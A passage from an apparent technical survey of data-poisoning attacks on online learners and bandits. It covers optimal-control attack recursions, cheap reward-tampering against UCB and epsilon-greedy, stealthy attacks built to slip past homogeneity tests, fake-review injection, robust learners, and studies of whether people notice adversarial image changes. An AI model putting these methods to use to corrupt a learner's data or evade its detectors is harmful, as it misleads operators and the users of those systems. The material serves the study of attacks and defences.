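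With several past values in the state, the same calculation uses matrices. Write the environment as $x_{t+1} = A x_t + B(u_t + w_t)$, where $w_t$ is a random disturbance, and the forecasts as $C x_t$. The lowest achievable cost from time $t$ onward has the form $x^\top P_t x + q_t^\top x$ plus a constant. The matrix $P_t$ plays the part of $S$, and the vector $q_t$ carries the information about the target path. The slides in which Zhu presented this work give the best attack as

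$$u_t = -\,\frac{2B^\top P_{t+1} A\, x_t + B^\top q_{t+1}}{2\,(\lambda + B^\top P_{t+1} B)},$$

and the recursion for $P_t$, slightly rearranged, is

$$P_t = C^\top Q\, C + A^\top P_{t+1} A - \frac{A^\top P_{t+1} B\, B^\top P_{t+1} A}{\lambda + B^\top P_{t+1} B}.$$

The first term is the penalty for the current forecasts, with $Q$ weighting some more than others. The second is the later penalty from the present state if the attacker did nothing this step. The third is how much acting now reduces the total penalty. A similar recursion gives $q_t$.

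The attacker can calculate all of this before the attack begins. Each nudge is then a fixed linear function of what the attacker observes. Disturbances that average zero don't change this rule, because they add the same amount to the expected objective whatever the attacker does.

This convenience depends on linear dynamics and squared costs. For nonlinear forecasters, Chen and Zhu instead planned the attack numerically and re-planned as it went on. Some recent work has the same restriction. In *Deception Against Data-Driven Linear-Quadratic Control* (2025), the learner is itself an adversary, who collects data on a system to learn the best linear-quadratic attack. The system's defender designs an input that corrupts these data so that the adversary learns an inferior policy chosen by the defender in advance. The paper leaves the extension to nonlinear control for future work.

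### Poisoning a stream of unknown data

In the fewest-steps problem the attacker supplies every item. In the online poisoning problem of Zhang and colleagues, the items come from elsewhere, and the attacker can only alter each one as it passes. The attacker sees the current item $z_t$ and the current model $\theta_t$, but not the items still to come or the distribution $P$ that produces them. If the attacker replaces $z_t$ with $a_t$, one version of the running cost is

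$$\|z_t - a_t\|^2 + \lambda \|\theta_t - \theta^\dagger\|^2,$$

where $\theta^\dagger$ is the target model. The cost at step $t$ carries a weight of $\gamma^t$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ is below 1.

The solution is *model predictive control*, a standard engineering method that revises the plan as new information arrives. At every step the attacker estimates the distribution from the items seen so far and draws some imaginary future items from the estimate. A numerical solver then finds the best changes to the current item and the next few imaginary ones. The attacker changes only the current item, waits for the next real one, and plans again. Each plan is an open-loop sequence, but re-planning makes the attack work something like a policy, since each new plan starts from the learner's actual state.

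The alternative is to train a neural network that maps the model and the current item directly to a change to that item. Zhang and colleagues did this with deep deterministic policy gradient, a reinforcement-learning method for continuous actions. Most of the computation then happens before the attack.

How much does the attacker lose by having to estimate the distribution? Let $V$ be the attacker's expected total cost. Zhang and colleagues compared the best policy for the estimated distribution $\hat P_t$ with the best policy for the true one, both facing the true data. With probability at least $1-\delta$, from any state,

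$$V^{\hat P_t} - V^{P} \;\le\; \frac{2\gamma\, C_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\frac{1}{2t}\ln\frac{2^{|\mathcal Z|+1}}{\delta}},$$

where $C_{\max}$ is the largest possible cost of one step, $t$ the number of items seen and $|\mathcal Z|$ the number of different items that can occur. The loss shrinks as one over the square root of $t$, so four times as much data halves the bound. An attacker who merely watches the stream for a while before starting therefore gives up less and less.

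The bound's constants are large. For a stream with 100 possible items, $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\delta = 0.05$, the total cost can never exceed $100\,C_{\max}$, and the bound drops below this only after about 1.4 million items. The logarithm also grows in proportion to the number of possible items, so the guarantee is vacuous in practice for images or text. It also assumes that the attacker solves the planning problem exactly, whereas the actual method looks only a few steps ahead. The bound is best read as explaining why estimation need not ruin the attack.

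In experiments, the planned attacks came close to optimal against both online logistic regression, a simple classifier, and online $k$-means, which groups unlabelled data around movable centres.

### When a greedy attack is good enough

In the room example, the greedy attacker's only mistake is giving the next hour too little weight. An attacker who looked one step ahead but counted the next gap 3.7 times would follow the optimal long-run rule exactly.

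Margiotta and colleagues tried this correction on poisoned labels. Their greedy attacker weighs the effort now against the harm at the next step, multiplied by a weight chosen beforehand in simulation. For a linear learner, the right weight is roughly the number of updates over which the learner forgets its past, which was 50 in their synthetic experiments. They compared this attack with a constant shift of the labels, a reinforcement-learning attack and a *clairvoyant* attack that knows all future data. No real attacker has that knowledge, but the clairvoyant attack gives a limit on what looking ahead could achieve. The constant attack had the highest running cost, and the greedy attack had the second highest, just above the clairvoyant one.

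This result is compatible with the 10,581 steps because the two attackers have different choices. Margiotta's attacker moves labels along a line between the truth and the target, and with large batches the learner's weights also move along a line, so the attacker only has to decide how far to move the labels. The attacker of Lessard and colleagues also chooses the features, so there are many routes to the target, and the greedy attacker takes a bad one. Changing the balance between distance and effort would not fix this, because that problem does not count effort.

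The greedy attack also works better when data arrive in small batches. If altering labels and missing the target have equal weight, a linear learner ends up on average 75% of the way to the target with one item per batch, 55% with ten, and 50% with very large batches. The attacker shifts every label in a batch by the same amount. With one item, that shift can be large when the item will move the learner a lot and small otherwise, but with more items it has to suit the average item. Choosing a separate shift for each item restores the 75% at any batch size but takes more computation.

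Losing access to some of the data hurts the attacker much more. In large batches, if the attacker controls a tenth of the items and doesn't account for the clean ones, the effect is the same as making the penalty on changes ten times larger. The learner then moves only 9% of the way toward the attacker's target.

### How far could any attacker get?

A numerical search can miss a better attack, so finding only weak attacks in an experiment does not prove that a learner is safe. Bose, Lessard and colleagues (2025), in *Keeping up with dynamic attackers*, instead calculated an upper limit on the harm that any attacker can do in the same control problem. The limit holds even for an attacker who watches every update and adapts. In their setting, the attacker supplies a fixed fraction $\epsilon$ of the items and chooses them freely from a permitted set.

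The method needs a function $h$ that assigns a number to every possible model. Suppose that for every model $\theta$ and every permitted item,

$$\text{harm}(\theta) + \mathbb{E}[h(\theta')] - h(\theta) \le c,$$

where $\theta'$ is the model after the next update. The harm at each step is then at most $c$ plus the expected fall in $h$. Once the learner has settled into its long-run behaviour, the rises and falls in $h$ cancel out, so the average harm cannot exceed $c$. Any $h$ gives a valid limit, and a well-chosen one gives a tight limit.

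In the shop example, the product score updates as $w' = 0.5w + 0.5y$. Suppose that honest ratings average 0, the attacker submits 1% of all ratings, and no rating can exceed 5. Let the harm be the score itself and choose $h(w) = 2w$. The left-hand side becomes $w + (w + \mathbb{E}[y]) - 2w = \mathbb{E}[y]$, which is at most $0.01 \times 5 = 0.05$. No strategy can therefore raise the long-run average score above 0.05. The attacker reaches this limit by sending a 5 at every opportunity, so planning ahead gains nothing in this example.

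For estimating averages and for linear classifiers, Bose and colleagues used a computer to search for a good quadratic $h$. They then attacked classifiers on three standard image collections, poisoning 1 to 5% of the data. The harm always stayed below the calculated limit. The harm from the best possible attack lies between the measured harm and the limit, so a wide gap may mean either that the attacks were weak or that the limit was loose. They also tested a model that scores chatbot answers for helpfulness, but trained only a linear layer on top of a fixed language model. They left deep learning for future work.

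### Unknown update rules and large models

All the planning methods above simulate the learner, so they need its update rule. An attacker who doesn't know the rule can estimate it from observations and plan with the estimate, as Chen and Zhu did for forecasters. Errors in the estimate compound over the length of the plan. Reinforcement learning doesn't need an estimate, but Margiotta and colleagues found that it needed longer data streams and more computing power than the greedy attack because it makes no use of the learning dynamics.

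An attacker can also settle for making the learner fail, without trying to choose exactly what it learns. In *Data Poisoning Attacks Can Systematically Destabilize Data-Driven Control Synthesis* (2026), an engineer designs a controller for a machine from recorded measurements, and the attacker alters the recording. The attacker knows neither the machine's dynamics nor the engineer's design method, so the altered data must make the machine unstable under every controller that meets a general condition.

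Attacks on larger models are hard to compute even when the attacker knows the learner's update rule. The clairvoyant attack became infeasible for a neural network with one hidden layer of 100 units, because the optimisation had too many local solutions. The reinforcement-learning attacker normally observes all of the learner's parameters, but this network had too many, so Margiotta and colleagues let it observe only the output layer. Even the greedy attack was slow to calibrate on LeNet, a small image classifier from the 1990s, and they ran it only once per setting. For two larger image networks, they attacked only the last layer and kept the rest fixed. Accuracy still collapsed once the penalty for altering labels fell below a critical value, so a partial attack can be enough when a company retrains only the top of a large model.

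Computing optimal attacks remains largely infeasible for deep networks that update all their parameters on a stream of data. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025), a survey, notes that many existing attacks already need extensive computing resources, and lists online and gradually accumulating attacks as topics for future research. Some theorists instead study what the attacker's resources allow in principle. *Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2026) models a zero-sum game between an attacker and a learner that takes on one task after another. It classifies attackers by whether the number of poisoned tasks keeps growing with the total number of tasks or stays finite, and by whether the size of each attack grows at least in proportion to time.

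## How much effort does it take to mislead a learner that follows rewards?

For large models, researchers can usually only search for strong attacks and report what they find, but the multi-armed bandit is simple enough for proofs. They have worked out how little effort an attack on it needs, how much harm that effort causes, and when a statistical test will detect the attack.

### Arms, regret and two learning rules

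A bandit learner chooses one of $K$ arms in each of $T$ rounds. Arm $i$ pays a random reward with an average $\mu_i$ that the learner does not know, and $\sigma$ describes how widely single rewards scatter around that average. *Regret* is the reward that the learner can expect to lose by not always choosing the best arm:

$$R_T = \mathbb{E}\sum_{t=1}^{T} (\mu^* - \mu_{I_t}),$$

where $\mu^*$ is the highest average and $I_t$ is the arm chosen in round $t$. If 10% of readers click on a news site's best article and 8% click on another, each showing of the second article adds 0.02 to the regret. A learner that chose at random forever would have a regret proportional to $T$. A good learner has *sublinear* regret, which means that the loss per round shrinks towards zero. For the best learners the total grows only with the logarithm of $T$.

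The *epsilon-greedy* rule picks the arm with the highest average reward so far, except that with a small probability $\epsilon_t$ it picks an arm at random. This probability usually falls in proportion to $1/t$. The UCB rule never picks at random. In the version that most of these studies attack, it chooses the arm with the largest value of

$$\hat\mu_i + 3\sigma\sqrt{\frac{\log t}{N_i}},$$

where $\hat\mu_i$ is the arm's average reward so far and $N_i$ is the number of times the learner has chosen it. The second term is the bonus for rarely tried arms. It rises slowly while the learner neglects an arm, so even a poor arm eventually gets another trial.

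### Why the attacker lowers the rivals' rewards

Jun and colleagues measure effort only by the total size of the changes to the rewards, whereas Zhu's cost function also adds a penalty for each round in which the learner picks a wrong arm. They call an attack successful if the share of rounds in which the learner picks an arm other than the attacker's target shrinks to zero.

In one simulation, arm 1 gives an average reward of 0.1 and arm 2 gives an average reward of 0, with $\sigma = 0.1$. Without an attack, an epsilon-greedy learner chose arm 2 in only 6 of 10,000 rounds. The attacker wants the learner to choose arm 2 in nearly every round.

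An attacker who knew both averages could use the *oracle attack*, as Jun and colleagues call it, and subtract 0.2 from the reward whenever the learner chooses arm 1. Arm 1 would then appear to have an average reward of −0.1, which would reverse the gap between the arms without changing its size. The learner would try arm 1 about 6 times, for a total effort of about 1.2. The attacker could also reverse the gap by adding 0.2 to every reward from arm 2, but the learner would then choose arm 2 in almost every round, and the total effort would be about 2,000. Lowering the rewards of the rival arms takes less effort because a successful attack makes the learner stop choosing them.

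The oracle attack works against any learner with sublinear regret, since such a learner soon gives up on arms that look worse. The faster it does so, the fewer rewards the attacker has to change.

Real attackers rarely know the averages. They could subtract a fixed guess from every rival's reward, but this works only if the guess is larger than the biggest gap between a rival and the target. Jun and colleagues replaced the guess with an estimate. Their attacker tracks the average reward of each arm and allows for an error of

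$$\beta(n) = \sigma\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}\log\frac{\pi^2 K n^2}{3\delta}}$$

after $n$ rewards. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the honest averages of all arms stay within this distance of the truth throughout the run. Whenever the learner tries a rival, the attacker subtracts just enough to keep the rival's average $2\beta$ below the target's. As rewards accumulate the error shrinks, and the reduction per trial approaches the true gap.

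The total effort of attacking an epsilon-greedy learner over a long run of $T$ rounds is roughly proportional to the sum of the gaps times $\log T$. Extending the run from ten thousand rounds to a hundred million therefore only doubles the effort. In the simulation, the attack made the learner choose arm 2 in 9,994 of the 10,000 rounds.

The result against UCB was more extreme. In a run of ten million rounds, the learner chose the target arm in all but two. Without an attack, it chose that arm only 156 times. The attacker leaves the first reward from each arm unchanged, so it altered only one of the ten million rewards.

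That change must have put the reward about 17 standard deviations below the arm's normal level. By round ten million, UCB's bonus for an arm with two trials is about $8.5\sigma$. The rival's average had to be at least that far below the target's, or the learner would have tried the rival again. The attacker altered only one of the rival's two rewards, so that reward had to fall about twice as far.

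### The cheapest attack on UCB

Zuo (2020), in *Near Optimal Adversarial Attack on UCB Bandits*, gives a short explanation of why a few large changes beat many small ones. Suppose the learner tries a rival $c$ times in $T$ rounds, and the rival's true average is $\Delta$ above the target's. To keep the learner away, the attacker has to lower the rival's average by this gap plus the bonus. The total effort is about

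$$c\left(\Delta + 3\sigma\sqrt{\frac{\log T}{c}}\right) = c\,\Delta + 3\sigma\sqrt{c\log T}.$$

Both terms grow with $c$, so the attacker should make the learner try the rival as rarely as possible. For a gap of 0.1, $\sigma = 0.1$ and ten million rounds, the formula gives:

| Trials of the rival | Average reduction per reward | Total effort |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.30 (13σ) | 1.3 |
| 10 | 0.48 (4.8σ) | 4.8 |
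| 100 | 0.22 (2.2σ) | 22 |
| 1,000 | 0.14 (1.4σ) | 138 |

The attack with the least total effort makes by far the most conspicuous single change.

If the attacker knows in advance how long the learner will run, $T$, one large reduction per rival near the start is enough, and the effort grows only with $\sqrt{\log T}$. Jun and colleagues had already found this rate, but left open whether an attacker who does not know $T$ could match it. Zuo's attack comes very close by making the required gap exponentially larger each time the learner returns to a rival. The number of returns then grows very slowly, with $\log\log T$.

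Zuo also proved the first lower bound on the effort. In its final version, *Near Optimal Adversarial Attack on Stochastic Bandits and Defenses with Smoothed Responses* (2024) shows that if the attacker's effort stays below roughly $\Delta + 0.22\,\sigma\sqrt{\log T}$, then with 90% probability UCB still chooses the better of two arms in more than one round in 26. No attack can therefore improve much on the $\sqrt{\log T}$ rate. The same rate holds for Thompson sampling, a rule that draws a random plausible average for each arm and picks the arm with the highest draw.

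Epsilon-greedy is harder to mislead, with a minimum effort proportional to $\Delta\log T$. It keeps trying the rival at random however low the rival's average, so the attacker has to cancel each true reward that would pull that average back up. Zuo suggests that UCB, arguably the most popular rule, may be the easiest to exploit.

### Adding a detector

In the results so far, nobody checks the rewards for tampering. *Stealthy Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Multi-Armed Bandits* (Wang, Wang and Wang, 2024) gives the learner a *test of homogeneity*, which checks whether all of an arm's rewards could have come from the same distribution. Hydrologists use such tests on rainfall records.

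After an arm's $n$th reward, the learner computes an interval extending $\beta(n)$ above and below the arm's running average. Without an attack, all the intervals for that arm should contain its true average. If an arm's intervals ever have no value in common, the learner raises the alarm. The probability of any false alarm, across all arms and the whole run, is at most $\delta$.

With two arms and $\delta = 0.05$, the interval extends $3.1\sigma$ on each side of the average after one reward and $2.5\sigma$ after two. The two intervals overlap only if the average moves by less than $5.6\sigma$ between the first reward and the second. In the ten-million-round simulation, the attacker had to lower the rival's average by about $8.5\sigma$ or more with one change, so this test would almost certainly have raised the alarm in the same round.

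An attacker who lowers the average gradually is still constrained by the first interval, which applies for the whole run. If $r_1$ is the first reward that the learner receives from the first arm it tries, the attacker cannot push that arm's average below $r_1 - \beta(1) - \beta(n)$ without triggering the alarm. As $n$ grows, this floor rises towards $r_1 - \beta(1)$. If the target's true average $\mu^\dagger$ is below $r_1 - \beta(1)$, the learner will go on preferring the first arm.

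Wang and colleagues turned this into a limit on every possible attack on UCB. Let $C$ be the total effort, and let $m = r_1 - \mu^\dagger - \beta(1)$ be positive. If the test has raised no alarm, then with probability at least $1 - 1/T^3$ the learner has chosen the target at most

$$\max\left\{\frac{3C}{m},\;\; \frac{81\,\sigma^2\log T}{m^2},\;\; \left(\frac{\pi^2 K}{3\delta}\right)^{2/5}\right\}$$

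times. Take ten arms with $\sigma = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.05$, so that $\beta(1)$ is 0.36, and suppose the first reward is 0.66 above the target's average. Then $m$ is 0.3. Over 10,000 rounds, the three terms are $10C$, 83 and 13. To get the target chosen 9,000 times without an alarm, the attacker needs an effort of at least 900. The effort now has to grow in proportion to the harm, while without the test it grew with the logarithm of $T$ or more slowly.

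The first arm matters so much because the attacker has no other reward to compare with its reward in the first round, and so can't tell how far to lower it. For each later arm, the attacker can choose a reduction at the arm's first trial and subtract the same amount every time after that, which leaves the arm's rewards as homogeneous as unaltered ones.

### When a stealthy attack still succeeds

A stealthy attack is possible if the first reward, $r_1$, is less than $\beta(1)$ above the target's average. Wang and colleagues' attacker leaves $r_1$ unchanged. It lowers the first reward of every other rival to well below $r_1$ and repeats that reduction at each later trial. Whenever the learner returns to the first arm, the attacker brings that arm's average to the lowest value the test allows. The chance that the test detects the attack is at most $\delta$, no higher than the limit on false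 alarms.

The effort and the number of times the learner tries rivals are again logarithmic. But the effort rises steeply as $r_1$ approaches the critical value. Halving the gap between them can make the bound on the effort four times as large against UCB and sixteen times as large against epsilon-greedy.

Whether the attack is possible depends partly on a single random reward. Suppose there are ten arms, with the numbers above, and the first arm's rewards follow a bell curve whose true average is 0.3 above the target's. The first reward is then high enough to rule out a low-effort, stealthy attack in about 27% of runs. If the gap is 0.5, this rises to 92%. The test gives the most protection when the target is much worse than the first arm, which is also when a successful attack would do the most harm.

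Wang and colleagues simulated 10 arms for 10,000 rounds and 30 arms for 20,000. They ran Jun and colleagues' older attack on UCB with ten gaps, doubling from $\beta(1)/8$ to $64\beta(1)$, and the test detected it with high probability. They stopped counting choices of the target once the test raised an alarm, so the older attack was credited with few, while the stealthy one continued to the end of the run. The experiments show how quickly the test detects an attack, but not how much of the harm the learner could undo, because the researchers did not study what it should do after an alarm.

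The protection also depends on the attacker not knowing the gaps. An attacker who knows them can use the oracle attack from the first round, and the test will not detect this because every reward from a given rival shifts by the same amount. On a news site, the attacker could erase every click on the rival articles from the start. The rivals' rewards would all be zero, so they would pass the test, and the target would need only a few clicks to look better. To catch this attacker, the site would need outside knowledge, such as the fact that articles of this kind usually get some clicks.

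Wang and colleagues constructed a learner with logarithmic regret that a stealthy attacker can mislead with high probability, whatever the first reward is. They also proved a limit like the one for UCB, but with $2\beta(1)$ in place of $\beta(1)$, for a class of learners whose own choices involve little randomness.

### Learners that tolerate tampering

A learner can also allow for false rewards. Suppose an attacker can change the rewards by at most $C$ in total, and the learner is given this limit. The average of $n$ rewards can then be wrong by at most an extra $C/n$, so the learner widens its error margin by that amount when deciding whether to drop an arm. An arm with a gap of $\Delta$ then needs roughly $C/\Delta$ additional trials. Each one loses $\Delta$, so the learner loses about $C$ more per arm.

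*Stochastic Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks* gives a lower bound of the order of $KC$ on the regret that an attack can add for any learner, where $K$ is the number of arms and $C$ is the attacker's budget. With ten arms, an attacker with a budget of 100 can reduce the learner's reward by an amount of the order of 1,000.

Usually the learner does not know $C$, and then it has to trade performance without an attack against tolerance of a large one. If its regret without an attack is of the order of $T^\alpha$, its regret under attack is at least of the order of $T^\alpha + C^{1/\alpha}$. Leaving out constants and the number of arms, this gives for a million rounds:

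| Attacker's budget $C$ | Learner with $\alpha = 1/2$ | Learner with $\alpha = 3/4$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 32,000 |
| 100 | 11,000 | 32,000 |
| 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 42,000 |

The learner with $\alpha = 1/2$ performs best when nobody attacks, but it can lose almost all its reward to an attack with a budget of 1,000. The other learner loses much more reward when there is no attack, but the same attack barely affects it. *Stochastic Linear Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks* (2020) gives the same limit for learners that predict rewards from features of the arms. If such a learner is close to optimal without an attack, it can no longer guarantee sublinear regret once the budget reaches about $\sqrt{T}$.

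Effort of $\sqrt{T}$ is still far more than the most efficient attacks on UCB need. Tolerant learners therefore protect against those attacks, but an attacker can mislead them with much more effort. The attackers in this section alter a reward after seeing which arm the learner chose, and Zuo notes that an attacker of this kind can mislead any low-regret learner with sublinear effort. Much of the earlier work on tolerant learners assumed a weaker attacker, who must decide on the changes before the learner chooses. Some learners are built for rewards that an opponent sets, and don't assume that an arm has a stable average. *Adversarial Attacks on Adversarial Bandits* (2023) proves that an attacker can steer even these learners to a chosen arm with sublinear effort, provided that their regret is sublinear.

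Zuo therefore drops low regret as the goal and measures the learner's reward as a fraction of what it could have earned. Two simple learners, modelled on how people with limited rationality make choices, keep this fraction as close to 1 as desired, as long as the attacker's total effort grows more slowly than the number of rounds. Both learners choose with some randomness and never completely stop trying any arm, so the attacker has to keep changing rewards for as long as they run. This randomness causes a small loss in every round, even when there is no attacker.

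### Fake records instead of altered rewards

Few attackers can overwrite what real customers report, but attackers can open fake accounts. *Practical Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits via Fake Data Injection* (Zeng, He and colleagues, 2025) studies an attacker who adds invented records to the learner's history. Each fake rating must be one a real user could give, such as one to five stars, so the attacker can't use a reward 17 standard deviations below normal.

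If a restaurant averages 4 stars from 100 ratings, an attacker needs 50 fake one-star ratings to bring the average down to 3. A learner using UCB then tries the restaurant less often. If the restaurant already has enough ratings, the learner stops trying it for a time that grows exponentially with the number of ratings. Zeng and colleagues proved that a sublinear number of fake records can mislead UCB, Thompson sampling and epsilon-greedy, even if the attacker can add them only in small batches at intervals.

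Their attacks still work by lowering the rivals' rewards, while real sellers often pay for praise. Researchers have observed Amazon sellers recruiting buyers in private Facebook groups and refunding their purchases in return for five-star reviews. *Beyond Reward Suppression* (Zeng, Poon and colleagues, 2026) shows when praise is the better choice. The attacker in this paper can only add fake records to the log of past data from which the learner starts, and cannot interfere once learning begins. Effort is the number of fake records.

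The difficult case is a target whose true average is close to the lowest possible reward. The attacker cannot push the rivals below the bottom of the scale, so it has to raise the target above it. Let $\rho$ be how far the target must appear above the bottom, and $R$ the width of the scale. Genuine poor ratings of the target will dilute the fake praise over $T$ rounds, so the attacker needs about $T\rho/R$ top ratings. Each rival also needs enough bottom ratings for its UCB bonus to fall below $\rho$. The total is about

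$$\frac{T\rho}{R} + \frac{9\sigma^2 (K-1)\log T}{\rho^2}.$$

A larger $\rho$ requires more praise but fewer bad reviews of the rivals. The total number of fake records is smallest when two thirds of them praise the target, and it then grows roughly with $T^{2/3}$. Zeng and colleagues proved that no attack in this setting can do substantially better if it has to make UCB choose the target in every round. If the target's average is well above the bottom of the scale, no praise is needed and the number of fake records is again proportional to $\log T$.

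A test of the attack used film ratings from the MovieLens database. The target was *Glitter*, which only 11 of 669 raters had given four stars or more, and the rivals were the films with the most ratings. After the attack, UCB chose *Glitter* in every round.

The number of fake records needed can be large even though it grows sublinearly. For ten films and a million rounds, the formula gives about 124,000 fake records, while the honest log in this experiment had only 50 records. An operator who looked at the size of the log would notice at once. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that their learner uses all the logged data without checking it, and they leave auditing and filtering to future work.

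### Decision problems that resist cheap poisoning

In an ordinary bandit, the attacker can lower one arm's reward without affecting what the learner believes about the others. Many larger systems use features to generalise from one option to another, which can protect them.

For example, suppose a learner assumes that an advertisement's reward is proportional to its size. A small advertisement of size 0.5 earns 0.5, and a large one of size 1 earns 1. The attacker wants the learner to show the small one. If the attack succeeds, the learner shows it almost all the time, so changing its reward each time would take too much effort. But if its rewards are left unaltered at 0.5, the learner infers that each unit of size earns 1 and predicts that the large advertisement will earn 1. Changing a few of the large advertisement's rewards would lower this prediction only temporarily.

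Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues found a general test for such cases. It applies to linear Markov decision processes, in which the learner's actions affect later situations, and both the rewards and the changes of situation are linear in known features. For a single situation, let $\phi_a$ be the features of action $a$, $\phi_\dagger$ those of the target action, and $\theta$ the true reward weights. The test looks for false weights $\theta^\dagger$ that give the target the largest possible lead $\epsilon$:

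$$\max_{\epsilon,\,\theta^\dagger}\; \epsilon \quad \text{subject to} \quad \phi_\dagger^\top\theta^\dagger = \phi_\dagger^\top\theta, \qquad \phi_\dagger^\top\theta^\dagger \ge \epsilon + \phi_a^\top\theta^\dagger \;\text{ for every other action } a,$$

with a limit on the size of $\theta^\dagger$. The first condition leaves the target's reward unchanged, so that the attacker spends nothing once the learner behaves as intended. With several steps, total future reward replaces immediate reward in the second condition, and the conditions apply only to situations that the target policy reaches.

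If the largest $\epsilon$ is positive, an attacker can impose the target policy with sublinear effort on any learner with sublinear regret. If it is zero or negative, the effort has to grow in proportion to the number of episodes, even against a standard, undefended learner. In the advertising example, the largest $\epsilon$ is −0.5. In an ordinary bandit, each arm has its own weight, which the attacker can lower separately.

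Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues tried the test on three simulated control tasks, including one in which the attacker tries to make a two-legged robot run backwards. These tasks are not linear, so they first trained a model to find features that make them approximately linear. For each task they collected 100 versions that the test classed as vulnerable and 100 that it classed as robust. The attacks succeeded in 97 to 100% of the vulnerable versions and, judged by the learner's final behaviour, failed in 88 to 93% of the robust ones.

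The same task could be vulnerable in one training run and robust in another, because each run produced different features. A designer might therefore make a system harder to poison by choosing its features well, though the theory gives no guarantee for the original nonlinear task. Robustness also applies only to one exact target policy, so an attacker who would accept a slightly different policy can run the test on a set of similar ones and pursue whichever gives the largest lead.

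## Is a low-effort attack hard to detect?

The attack on UCB that takes the least total effort makes one enormous change to a reward, and a homogeneity test detects it almost immediately. In most other areas of adversarial machine learning, however, researchers still treat small changes as hard to detect.

### Why researchers limit the size of changes

Research on test-time attacks relies on this assumption most heavily. To a computer, a photograph is a long list of numbers, with three brightness values (red, green and blue) for every pixel, each between 0 and 255. If an attacker changes the $i$th value by $\delta_i$, researchers usually measure the size of the whole change by its *p-norm*,

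$$\|\delta\|_p = \Big(\sum_i |\delta_i|^p\Big)^{1/p}.$$

The $p$-norm adds up the sizes of all the changes when $p = 1$, and is the ordinary straight-line distance when $p = 2$. As $p$ grows, the largest change counts for more, and at $p = \infty$ only the largest change counts. The "0-norm" is the number of altered values.

These measures are easy to work with, and they let researchers set a clear limit on the size of a change. Two teams that both allow changes of up to 8 brightness levels can compare their attacks, and a defender can try to prove that no change within that limit will alter the classifier's output.

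The usual justification, though, is that small changes are hard to detect. Sen, Zhu and colleagues (2019) point out in *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* that this assumes an inspector who looks for suspicious items before they reach the classifier. If the inspector is a person who can compare the altered picture with the original, there must be some size of change below which the two look the same.

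There is good evidence that, for one kind of attack, people detect larger changes more easily than smaller ones. Redgrave and Czajka (2025), in *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, asked 330 people to judge whether photographs of birds had been altered. Each person saw ten photographs in five versions: the original, and four in which an attack had changed each pixel value by at most 1, 2, 4 or 8 levels. People almost always missed changes of 1 level. They spotted changes of 4 levels more often than not, and changes of 8 levels over 80% of the time.

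The result casts doubt on the usual limit of 8 levels in studies that test a single size of alteration. The participants had seen examples beforehand and were looking for alterations, so they were probably more watchful than an ordinary viewer.

### Changes of the same size can look very different

Sen and colleagues studied what happens when the kind of change varies as well as its size. They first surveyed 32 papers on attacks and found that 27 of them, each with over 100 citations, used p-norms. A fifth of the 27 assumed without evidence that p-norms match human perception, and half used them because earlier papers had. The rest gave no justification.

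The hypothesis behind this practice is that, for some value of $p$, every picture has a threshold, and a typical person notices a change to the picture if and only if its p-norm reaches that threshold. To test this, Sen and colleagues showed people photographs of a panda, a macaw and a cat. For each of ten kinds of change to each photograph, participants pressed a key to strengthen the change step by step until they could just see a difference. Of the 68 people who enrolled, 42 passed all the checks for attentiveness.

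Eight of the ten kinds of change altered $s$ chosen values by $a$ levels each. The p-norm of such a change is $a\,s^{1/p}$, so two changes that alter the same number of values should become visible at the same $a$, whatever the correct $p$ is. This let the researchers test every p-norm at once.

The changes became visible at different values of $a$. Two of the changes to the cat each altered 288 red values. The median participant noticed the change at 62 levels when the altered values were scattered at random, and at 37 levels when they were around the eyes. A typical participant would therefore miss a scattered change of 50 levels but notice a change of 40 levels around the eyes, even though the scattered change is larger in every p-norm with $p > 0$.

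For the panda, changing more of the picture made the change harder to see. The median participant noticed a change to a central square at 6 levels, but noticed the same change to the whole picture only at 9.5. Sen and colleagues suspect that the edge of the square stood out against the black-and-white animal.

Some of the mismatches were very large. Participants typically first noticed a change to 96 scattered pixels of the panda when the change's 1-norm was about 9,000. A standard adversarial attack on the same picture had a 1-norm of more than a million, because it changed values across the whole image by about 4 levels each.

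Three more elaborate measures also failed: the earth mover's distance, which measures how far the picture's distribution of brightness has shifted; a structural similarity index designed to judge the quality of compressed images; and the distance between a neural network's internal representations of the two pictures. The 3-norm fitted best of all the measures tested, but not well. For the panda, the median change that people noticed was about three times as large in the 3-norm when the whole picture changed as when only the central square did.

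The study used only three photographs, and participants could always return to the original. A real inspector often sees only the altered picture.

*SCOOTER* (Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues, 2025) came closer to that situation. It tested six attacks that don't limit pixel changes but are designed to produce a natural-looking picture, for example by recolouring a wall. Each of 346 participants saw 50 real and 50 attacked photographs, drawn separately at random, and rated each one from −2 (definitely modified) to +2 (definitely real). An attack would pass if the average ratings of real and attacked pictures were within 0.2 of each other.

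| Attack | Typical change | Success against the classifier | Gap in human ratings | Automated quality score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvPP | sharper edges, distorted background | 8% | 1.1 | 17 |
| ACA | a new picture loosely based on the old one | 43% | 1.9 | 11 |
| SemAdv | shifted colours | 14% | 2.0 | 21 |
| DiffAttack | altered edges and textures | 45% | 2.4 | 21 |
| cAdv | patches of colour | 31% | 2.6 | 19 |
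| NCF | strong recolouring | 92% | 2.7 | 31 |

None of the six attacks came close to passing. The automated score combines eight standard measures of how well a set of images matches real photographs, and a higher score is meant to indicate a better match. It ranked the attacks in almost the opposite order to people, and the attack that people found most obvious scored highest. The classifier in this experiment had been trained to resist small changes, which may have forced the attacks to make more visible ones.

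How well an attack is hidden depends partly on the inspector. Fazlija and colleagues also used GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, to inspect the pictures. It rated 89% of the DiffAttack pictures as modified but only 29% of the AdvPP ones, although people on average rated both sets as modified.

### Small changes that cannot happen by chance

Many of the systems in earlier sections change over time, and their operators have no unaltered version to compare with. *Balancing detectability and performance of attacks on the control channel* (Russo and Proutiere, 2021) studies an attacker who alters a controller's instructions on their way to the system. For example, a warehouse manager might order ten items and the attacker changes the order to seven. The manager sees the resulting stock level but not the altered order.

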